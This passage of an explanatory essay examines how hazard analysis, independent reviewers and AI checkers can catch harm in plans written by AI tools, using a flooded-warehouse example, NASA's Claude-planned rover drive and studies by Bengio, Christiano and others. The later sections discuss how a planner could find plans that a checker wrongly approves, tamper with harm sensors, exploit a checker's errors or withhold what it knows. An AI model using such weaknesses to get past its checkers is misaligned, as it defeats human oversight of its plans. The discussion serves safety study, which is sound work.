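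That month the rover also made its first drives along routes planned by generative AI. NASA worked with Anthropic, whose Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data to identify boulders, sand ripples and other features. The models then produced a path with waypoints, places where the rover takes up new instructions. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

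Before the rover drove Claude's route, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables to make sure the instructions would work with its flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and looked for hazards.

Engineers then reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that people also used the rover's own pictures to plan the start of the second drive. NASA's announcement describes the routes as planned without the input of human route planners,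 which is true of Claude's waypoints but not of the whole route the rover drove.

The rover also did some planning. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how its self-driving software compared possible paths from moment to moment between waypoints. The software could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map.

The drivers' change to the route in the corridor is a good example of a useful check, because they had information that the planner lacked. We don't know whether the rover would have got into trouble without the change, and two short drives are too few to show how often Claude's routes need correcting.

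Space missions are also a favourable case because most of the serious harms that engineers worry about, such as a flat battery or a stuck rover, would stop the mission from reaching its goals. Engineers therefore look for these harms when they check whether the plan will work. Perseverance has no people near it to harm, so its record provides little evidence about whether the same checks would catch a plan that achieves its goal by harming somebody else.

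### Harm that monitoring can't prevent

Monitoring works best when somebody can still stop the plan and try something else. The Remote Agent's operators had time to look for the deadlock, but some mistakes are permanent by the time anyone notices them. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. A signal can take about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the rover has already acted by the time operators see a problem.

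Even on Earth, delay can make a monitor useless for stopping a plan. Suppose it takes 12 hours to pump out the warehouse, and the water takes 20 hours to flow from the drain to a sensor at the town's waterworks. The sensor would detect the solvent eight hours after the pumping had finished. That would be too late to stop plan A, though the waterworks could still shut its intake. If the sensor were at the mouth of the drain and took a reading every ten minutes, the crew could stop after pumping at most about 1.4 per cent of the water, and testing the water before pumping would let them avoid draining any of it.

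The sensor also has to measure the right thing. A thermometer at the mouth of the drain would give accurate readings without detecting the solvent flowing past it. Before the pumps start, someone has to decide what to measure and where.

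## Hazard analysis by people who did not make the design

Engineers who build chemical plants, aircraft and medical equipment also have to work out in advance what could go wrong and what to watch for. They use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a design or procedure could cause harm. A team usually does this after there is a design to examine, and the team often includes people who didn't work on it. If such teams reliably find the serious dangers, they can do the search instead of the planning tool.

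### Looking for parts that fail

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from single parts or steps. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes how hospitals do it. The team maps the process as a sequence of steps and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure for how often it occurs ($O$), how severe its effects are ($S$) and how hard it is to detect ($D$), usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number,

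$$\text{RPN} = O \times S \times D$$

and the team deals with every failure above a chosen cut-off.

Suppose a team analyses plan A. A leaking hose is common but minor and scores $8 \times 2 \times 4 = 64$. A fire in the pump's fuel tank is rare but could kill someone, and it scores $1 \times 10 \times 6 = 60$. The leak ranks above the fire, so a sensible team also looks at severity by itself.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can easily miss the danger in plan A, which poisons the town even though the pump, hose and drain all work. A team that asks only how each part could fail may never discuss the solvent in the water.

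### Guide words for the pumping step

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team starts from what the designers intend to happen and looks for departures from it. Rausand (2005) describes it as a structured examination of a planned or existing process by people from several disciplines. Chemical engineers developed the method, which now has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

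The team pairs guide words from a short list with quantities such as flow, pressure and time. In teaching material from the University of Idaho, "more" paired with "flow" means high flow, and "other than" paired with "flow" means the wrong material. For each combination, the team lists possible causes and consequences, judges whether the existing protections are adequate, and suggests improvements.

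Suppose the warehouse has a basement, and the plan is to pump it out over 12 hours with petrol-driven pumps. Five guide words might produce this:

| Guide word | Departure from the plan | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More | The pumps empty the basement too fast | Waterlogged ground outside pushes the walls in |
| Less | Debris slows the flow, so the pumps run indoors all night | Carbon monoxide poisons the crew |
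| Reverse | The river rises and water comes back up the drain | The warehouse floods again |
| Other than | The pumps move something besides water | Solvent reaches the town's waterworks |
| Late | Pumping starts three days late | Rusting drums leak more solvent |

A tool with rules about where contaminated water may go would miss the collapsing walls, the carbon monoxide and the returning river. The phrase "other than" also prompts the team to ask what else might be in the water before anyone has heard about the leak. Someone who stocked the shelves could answer immediately, but a team of pump specialists might think only of mud.

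### Orders that do harm although nothing breaks

Some accidents happen even when every component is working. Slides on the website of IPA, a Japanese information technology agency, give the example of the Hitomi satellite, which was lost in 2016 after engineers set the wrong values for its emergency mode. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find the hazards behind such accidents. The main guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

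Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. For plan A, they might go like this:

1. *Define the purpose.* The loss to prevent is illness in the town, and the hazard is contaminated water leaving the site.
2. *Model the control structure.* The manager gives orders, the crew run the pumps, and the manager learns about the water only from what the crew see and smell.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* These are orders that cause harm in some circumstances, including orders that come too late or that nobody gives. Starting the pumps is unsafe if the water contains solvent.
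4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The team asks why somebody would give the unsafe order. The manager might believe the water is clean because the plan doesn't mention a test, and pump exhaust might hide the smell.

The fourth step directs attention to information the manager lacks, which a list of broken parts would not.

All three methods fit the separation reply well, since the team can start once the tool has finished its plan. But the loss scenarios and the consequences in the HAZOP table are predictions, so the team needs an outcome model that covers walls, exhaust fumes and rivers. The planner can do without that model only because the team supplies it.

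### How much one team finds

Nobody has a complete list of the dangers in a real workplace, so researchers can't count what a team missed. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) instead compared two teams that studied a London service for monitoring patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on a method in which people answer "what if?" questions about each step.

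The FMEA team found 72 risks and the "what if?" team found 61. Of the 72, 16 fully matched a risk on the other team's list and 14 partly matched one. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious and worth pursuing, none fully matched a risk on the other list and five partly matched one.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks there were altogether, by a method that biologists use to count animals. If partial matches count as half, the lists share about 23 risks. Then the total is about

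$$N \approx \frac{72 \times 61}{23} \approx 190$$

which agrees with the figure that Potts and colleagues calculated with a slightly different formula. Together the teams had found about 110, so some 80 risks were on neither list. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If both teams tended to find the obvious ones, the true total is higher. On the other hand, the two researchers who compared the lists often disagreed at first about what counted as a match, so the figure of 190 is only a guide.

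The hazards both teams missed are more worrying than the total. Investigations of earlier incidents at the service had shown that poor communication with family doctors and other services was a major danger, but it was almost absent from both lists. The teams had worked from a diagram of the steps the service controlled, which ended where patients passed to somebody else. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither team mentioned needle injuries, although the clinics take blood.

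A diagram of plan A that stopped at the drain would have the same effect. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining their results with records of past incidents, but in the radiotherapy review, 49 of 62 studies used only one method.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A second team helps most if it doesn't share the designers' blind spots. People can be independent of a design in several ways, and a reviewer who has one kind of independence may lack the others:

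| Kind of independence | What it would mean for plan A | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The engineer doesn't report to the warehouse manager | The manager can overrule the engineer |
| Money | The fee is the same whether the engineer approves or refuses | Engineers who refuse get no more work |
| Information | The engineer samples the water and checks the inventory | The engineer reads only the tool's summary |
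| Method | The engineer looks for harm in a different way from the tool | Both work from the same checklist |

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an outside reviewer can share the designers' information. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a single sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Faulty readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

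Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement.

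In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that speed and altitude readings disagreed. On the first aircraft, MCAS or the system it belonged to pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had encountered the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

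The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews and accepts manufacturers' safety assessments, so a separate organisation could have caught the mistake. But Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so a reviewer who had learned from that guidance would have had little reason to question them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate how pilots might err with a particular design.

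An engineer could make a similar mistake about plan A by rating solvent a minor hazard because crews can smell it. That would be reasonable in a quiet room, but not beside a petrol pump in a building full of dirty water. The team therefore has to predict how people will behave in the conditions the danger creates.

### Independent programmers with the same bugs

Leveson had studied shared mistakes long before the 737 MAX. A method from 1978 aims to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most of the versions produce. This works very well if the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986.

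Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

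The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$, independent mistakes would have produced about

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j \approx 127$$

such tests, or a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

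Some programmers had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. The specification did not cause these mistakes, and students from both universities made the shared ones.

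A second program was still worth adding. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54, compared with about 1,900 if the mistakes had been independent. Engineers who had relied on independence would have been far too confident in the pair.

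The programs were short and most of the programmers were inexperienced, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other software. The result is also only indirect evidence about teams that look for hazards. Still, people with the same training may have trouble noticing the same dangers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the technique again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, though models can share mistakes too.

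### Plans that change before a team can meet

Engineers usually analyse designs that have detailed drawings and familiar parts, and the finished plant may run for decades. Plans from an AI tool may have none of these advantages. The two workshops in London took 40 person-hours in total, including a lunch break, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. A plan with 20 steps, four quantities and seven guide words gives a HAZOP team up to 560 combinations. Many make no sense, but discussing half of the 560 for two minutes each would take more than nine hours. During that time, the tool could rewrite the plan, for example because a pump was unavailable.

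An ammonia plant that AI agents designed in October 2026 shows the difference in speed. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 5.5 a written brief and a set of engineering programs. They produced a preliminary design, including drawings, equipment data and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for $224 in computing charges, of which the HAZOP accounted for about $12. In one HAZOP entry, a furnace's temperature controller reads too low, so the furnace burns too much fuel and its tubes rupture. Schweidtmann treats every entry as a proposal because no human HAZOP team has met.

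Other copies of the same model reviewed the work. They found real defects, such as a failure to consider burst tubes in some heat exchangers, but Schweidtmann doesn't regard these reviewers as independent. Automated checks caught all 19 faults that he planted with the checks' rules in mind. A separate AI session then wrote 12 more faults without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four. They gave no warning about a valve that had been changed so that it would open if it failed.

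Schweidtmann also asked an agent to increase the plant's output by a fifth. In 49 minutes, and for less than $9, it changed 128 files, and the checks found no errors. But the agent hadn't enlarged any pipes, and it reported that by its own calculation 36 of them would now carry fluid too fast. The change also made two of the earlier reviews out of date. A team that needs several days for a HAZOP can't repeat it after every 49-minute revision, so people have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new one.

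Natural-gas ammonia plants are also among the best documented in chemistry. Schweidtmann expects more trouble with new processes, which lack data on reactions and costs. Human analysts would have the same difficulty, since they can't look up how an unfamiliar process has failed.

### AI systems that write hazard analyses

If a team can't keep up, an AI system could do some of its work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases set aside from a collection of 3,000 from the car industry. In every case a car produces driving force that nobody requested, while the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. The models had to describe the danger and rate its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the engineering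 requirements are.

The models were very good at naming the people at risk. They were much worse at choosing the safety level. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, with rare levels counting as much as common ones. The researchers call the models' accounts of hazards plausible, but the best model scored only 0.2 out of 1 for reproducing the chain of events in the engineers' accounts.

Many of the models' errors in rating risk came from misjudging whether people could control the situation, the same kind of judgement that failed for the 737 MAX. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of dangerous cases they assigned to the level with no special safety requirements from 14.9 to 41 per cent. Newer models may do better, and the test covers only one kind of malfunction.

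*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reviews research on language models in safety engineering. The recurring problems it reports include missed rare hazards and generic or duplicate entries. An AI's list can still help if it contains dangers that people missed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the benefit depends on when people see the list. An engineer who reads it first tends to check its entries instead of looking for others, and may doubt a danger that the AI left out.

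Suppose a plan has 100 hazards, and an AI and an engineer working separately would each find half of them at random. Together they would find 75. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only a fifth of the remaining 50, the total is 60. Siddique therefore recommends that people finish their own analysis before they see the AI's. His argument is mainly theoretical, and he estimated, rather than measured, that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying the AI's output. But the precaution requires little beyond the time for a separate analysis.

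### Analysing the tool instead of every plan

People can also analyse a planning tool once, before it writes any plans. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They listed the people the agent affects, what those people value and how the agent could harm them. One danger was that the agent might move a meeting and tell colleagues the reason was a medical appointment.

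They turned this danger into a rule that private details of an event may not reach people who aren't attending it, unless the user agrees. Separate software would enforce the rule by inspecting each action before the agent could carry it out. In a simplified mathematical model of the system, a program searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them. The researchers have not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

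A team could do the same for a tool that plans how to pump water out of flooded buildings. Recommending a pump without knowing what the building stored is unsafe whatever the plan's other details, so the team could come up with the rule requiring a water test without waiting for an accident.

Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything. A team that knows its tool will only empty buildings of water can think about water, pumps and drains. If the tool might plan a drug trial or a bridge repair, much of the hazard analysis can't be done until there is a particular plan to examine.

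## AI systems that judge plans they did not write

Engineers can take days to analyse a plan that an AI tool rewrites in minutes. Some researchers therefore want another AI system, or mathematical software, to predict what each plan would do and reject the dangerous ones. The planner could then keep modelling only goal effects, because the checker would have the open-ended outcome model.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

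Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a numerical guarantee. This might be a proof that a system never causes a certain harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's output affects the world, including where water goes after it enters a drain.
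- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. For the warehouse, it might require that no solvent reaches the town's waterworks.
- The *verifier* checks the output against the specification, using the world model, and produces evidence that other people can inspect.

This design fits the separation reply very well because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner was built or whether anyone understands it. But the world model has to cover every possible effect that matters to the specification. If the model leaves out what happens past the drain, the verifier can produce a valid proof that plan A is safe even if the plan causes harm there.

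Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The weakest world models include simulators that are learned from data and that nobody can interpret. Better ones would consist of causes and probabilities that human experts had fully audited, and the most ambitious would come with proofs that they follow from the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics couldn't predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

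One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, people should have at least $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent, confidence in a proof that covers 20 steps. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. That last reply is weaker, because an AI might have an accurate model that nobody can audit, and because Plan A does its damage without sophisticated planning.

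Safety is much easier to guarantee for narrow machines. One proposed example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of forbidden sequences but no general definition of harm.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that the most advanced AI could do economically valuable work where safety is critical. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, one team was to develop the necessary machine learning from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

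ARIA cancelled that part before choosing a team. ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leader expected new commercial models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved its effort to a language and software platform in which people and AI systems can write world models and specifications and check proofs. The current aim, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, is to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

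Those fields suit the method because engineers can often state exactly what a program or a chip should do. Success there would be weaker evidence that the method works on plans for flooded buildings, because somebody would still have to find out where the drain goes.

### Three theories about the flood water

A checker may have to judge plan A without knowing whether the water contains solvent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare such a checker to a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world that fits the evidence, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee always adopted its members' highest estimate of harm, it would never underestimate the risk, but one eccentric member could make it reject every plan. The checker therefore has to consider how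 plausible each theory is.

It starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each theory $\tau$ before seeing the data $D$. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, the probability after seeing the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

Suppose the only observation is that the crew smell nothing unusual. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

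| Theory | Prior | Chance of smelling nothing | Posterior | Chance that plan A poisons the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Solvent, and the drain's filter works | 30% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Solvent, and the filter is broken | 20% | 10% | 4% | 50% |

The average of the three theories' risk estimates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is about 2.1 per cent. Plan A passes if the company's limit is 5 per cent.

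Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules. Under the simpler one, the checker multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimated probability of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0, 0.0012 and 0.02, so it selects the theory with the broken filter. It then uses that theory's estimate of harm, 50 per cent, and rejects plan A.

They proved that with enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that one theory on the list is exactly right and has a prior above zero, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the observations are independent samples from an unchanging source. It doesn't establish how much data is enough, but a single observation, such as one sniff of the water, is certainly too little.

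The other rule works even if the source of the data changes. The checker ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $K_\alpha$ the list of kept theories, then

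$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$.

In the example, the fractions are 100 per cent, 6.25 per cent and 4 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the checker drops the theory that the filter is broken, estimates the risk at 2 per cent and approves plan A. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, it keeps all three theories and rejects the plan. The broken-filter theory had a prior of 20 per cent. If that theory is true, an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent is small enough for a 90 per cent guarantee, because 0.01 is less than $0.1 \times 0.2$.

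Nobody can check this condition in practice, because it depends on the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true. If that prior is one in a million, a 90 per cent guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below one in ten million. The checker would then keep some far-fetched theories, and one of them might predict that the tankers in plan B will crash into the river. If none of the theories mentions solvent, the true theory has a prior of zero and no value of $\alpha$ is small enough.

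The cautious rules can help when a plan interferes with the evidence of harm. Harm might be defined as poisoned water in one theory and as a sensor reading that shows poisoned water in another. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit any data equally well, so the checker should keep both. If it treats tampering with the sensor as a harm, it can reject a plan to tamper before anybody tries it.

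### When the machine explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions, up to 25 times, and learned from the rewards which of 1,024 descriptions of the game was true. A reward above a certain level made a machine in the game explode, which imitated a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With a very small $\alpha$, the second rule blocked nearly everything, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the rule blocked very little and the machine often exploded. With values in between, it performed about as well as simply averaging the theories, so this game doesn't show that the more cautious calculation is worth using.

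Even a checker given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent risk for each action. Twenty-five actions at that limit have about a 93 per cent chance ($1-0.9^{25}$) of causing at least one explosion. A plan checker therefore needs a limit on the risk of the whole plan as well as of each step.

Real problems also have far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find the cautious theories, but the networks' errors could break the guarantee. They leave open how to stop a planner from learning to exploit those errors.

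### Scientist AI as a filter

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to become a practical version of this checker. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could block agents' risky actions and also judge the answers of narrower systems, or even the output of another copy of itself.

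They also identify a difficulty with unusual plans. The checker has to estimate

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) = \frac{P(\text{harm and plan})}{P(\text{plan})}$$

If it is almost certain that nobody would carry out a plan, the AI judging it is dividing one tiny number by another, and a small error in either can change the answer completely. They recommend caution in such cases. But people would want a superhuman planner partly for ideas that nobody would otherwise try, and a cautious filter might reject many of these.

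*Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, July 2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case for an AI that would judge and block the models companies already run. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the AI would catch.

Simpler filters already work with today's agents. In *OSGuard* (2026), a separate language model receives the user's instruction, the state of the computer and the action an agent proposes. It allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it gives a reason, and the agent proposes another action. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes GuardAgent, which turns safety rules into code that checks planned actions, and VeriGuard, which checks each action against a policy it has verified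 in advance. People still have to write precise specifications for such systems.

### A planner and a supervisor that learn together

A checker can fall behind a planner that learns things the checker doesn't. Paul Christiano discussed this problem in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans with bad effects within a day, then gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends something harmful in the long run. The supervisor has never seen a plan like it and approves it.

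Christiano asked how the planner could have learned to plan years ahead without carrying out any such plans. Whatever the answer, he saw no reason why the supervisor couldn't learn in the same way. He described a design in which both are parts of one neural network:

1. The planner proposes plans, and people reward it when they judge that the consequences would be good.
2. The supervisor answers people's questions about consequences, such as what will happen to the temperature of a room if somebody turns on a machine. People reward it for answers they judge to be accurate.
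3. Both receive the same data, and training shapes the network's internal workings to help with both jobs.
4. People use the supervisor's answers when they judge the planner's next proposals.

Alfour suggested that a planner might look up teaching methods online, try nine that fail and find that the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same ten attempts. He wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, which is less demanding than foreseeing everything.

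This is a good reply to the scenario in which only the planner improves. But seeing the same data doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will judge new kinds of plan well. Christiano expected training to correct a systematically overconfident supervisor, but training can do this only for predictions that somebody can score. If a plan's harmful effects take ten years to appear, people have to judge the prediction long before anyone can score it.

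Christiano was most concerned about cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. He pointed out that training could always settle on a supervisor that reports what the planner believes, and would produce something else only if it scored better. That can happen when people do the scoring. Suppose the network has correctly predicted that the flood water will contain solvent, but the people rating its answers are sure the water is clean. They will rate the false answer "the river will stay clean" above the truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, among the objections to its own safety argument.

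Alfour also worried that important knowledge would end up outside the network, in a larger system made up of the planner and its tools. Christiano answered that the supervisor could give the planner a low reward for using a tool in a risky way. He expected AI systems to get better at handling such problems as the problems grew, while Alfour thought the problems might grow too quickly.

### Mistakes that AI models share

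If the planner's network contains nothing about solvent, a supervisor in the same network can't warn anyone about it. Using a separate model helps only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

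Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but only by about two percentage points on this test. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even if they came from different companies. When a model graded another model's answers, it often accepted a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. It also rejected right answers to questions it got wrong itself, so it underrated more accurate models. A weak checker may likewise reject some of a strong planner's best ideas.

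Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. For yes-or-no questions, a simple form of it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a planner and a checker each judge whether plans are safe, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. Independent mistakes would give $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the checker would share 10 per cent of the planner's mistakes. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is actually 0.91, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the checker shares 55 per cent of them. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company that tested only the checker's accuracy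 wouldn't notice the difference.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

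These models are old and the results come mostly from exam questions, so they don't measure how often current models overlook the same hazard in a plan. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a checker from another company is independent. Knight and Leveson's programmers also made the same mistakes while working separately.

The warehouse company could use both a supervisor that shares the planner's knowledge and a checker with different knowledge. Suppose the planner proposes 100 harmful plans. Its network contains enough information to predict the harm in 70 of them but not in the other 30. A supervisor that shares the network catches the 70 if it reports everything the network contains. A weaker checker that learned separately might catch half of each group. The results would be:

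| Checker | Harmful plans missed |
|---|---|
| Shares the network and reports everything | 30 |
| Separate but weaker | 50 |
| Both | 15 |
| Shares the network but reports only half of the harms it could predict | 65 |

Sharing knowledge is therefore valuable only if the supervisor reports that knowledge, and getting it to do so is Christiano's open problem. Using both checkers catches the most harm, but the company would pay for two systems and lose every good plan that either one rejected.

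### Judging plans without searching for them

To catch harms that nobody listed, a checker needs a way to predict a plan's outcomes and a standard for judging them. Both are important parts of an agent, so the checker's builders face much of the difficulty on the first side of the dilemma.

The checker doesn't have to search for plans, however, and this makes its mistakes less dangerous. Suppose every plan in a set of 1,000 is too risky, but the checker has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking any one of them for safe. If the mistakes are independent, a planner that searches the whole set for a plan the checker would approve has a $1-0.995^{1000}$, or about 99 per cent, chance of finding one. Designers can limit this danger by restricting how often the planner may consult the checker and by not training it on the checker's verdicts. A filter that explains every rejection and lets the planner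 try again loses some of that protection.

Bengio and colleagues' cautious checker searches through theories for the most worrying plausible one. If it wrongly treats a far-fetched theory as plausible, it will usually reject a good plan, which causes a financial loss rather than a poisoning.

Some filters also replace unsafe actions. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a filter with a monitor that detects unsafe actions and a fallback policy that supplies safe alternatives. For the warehouse, designers could set the fallback in advance as "call for tankers". A filter that has to work out its own alternative is also a planner, and somebody should check its plans.

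*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted AI if a trustworthy checker has to be just as intelligent. It also argues from its theorems that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The theorems are about prompts, not finished plans, but the question about the untrusted AI applies to both.

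One possible answer is that predicting a plan's results doesn't produce a good plan. Developers could generate plans at random and keep the one a trusted checker scored highest. This might be enough to choose between drains and tankers. But random plans for curing a disease would almost never include one that worked, so developers would still want a system skilled at searching for one.
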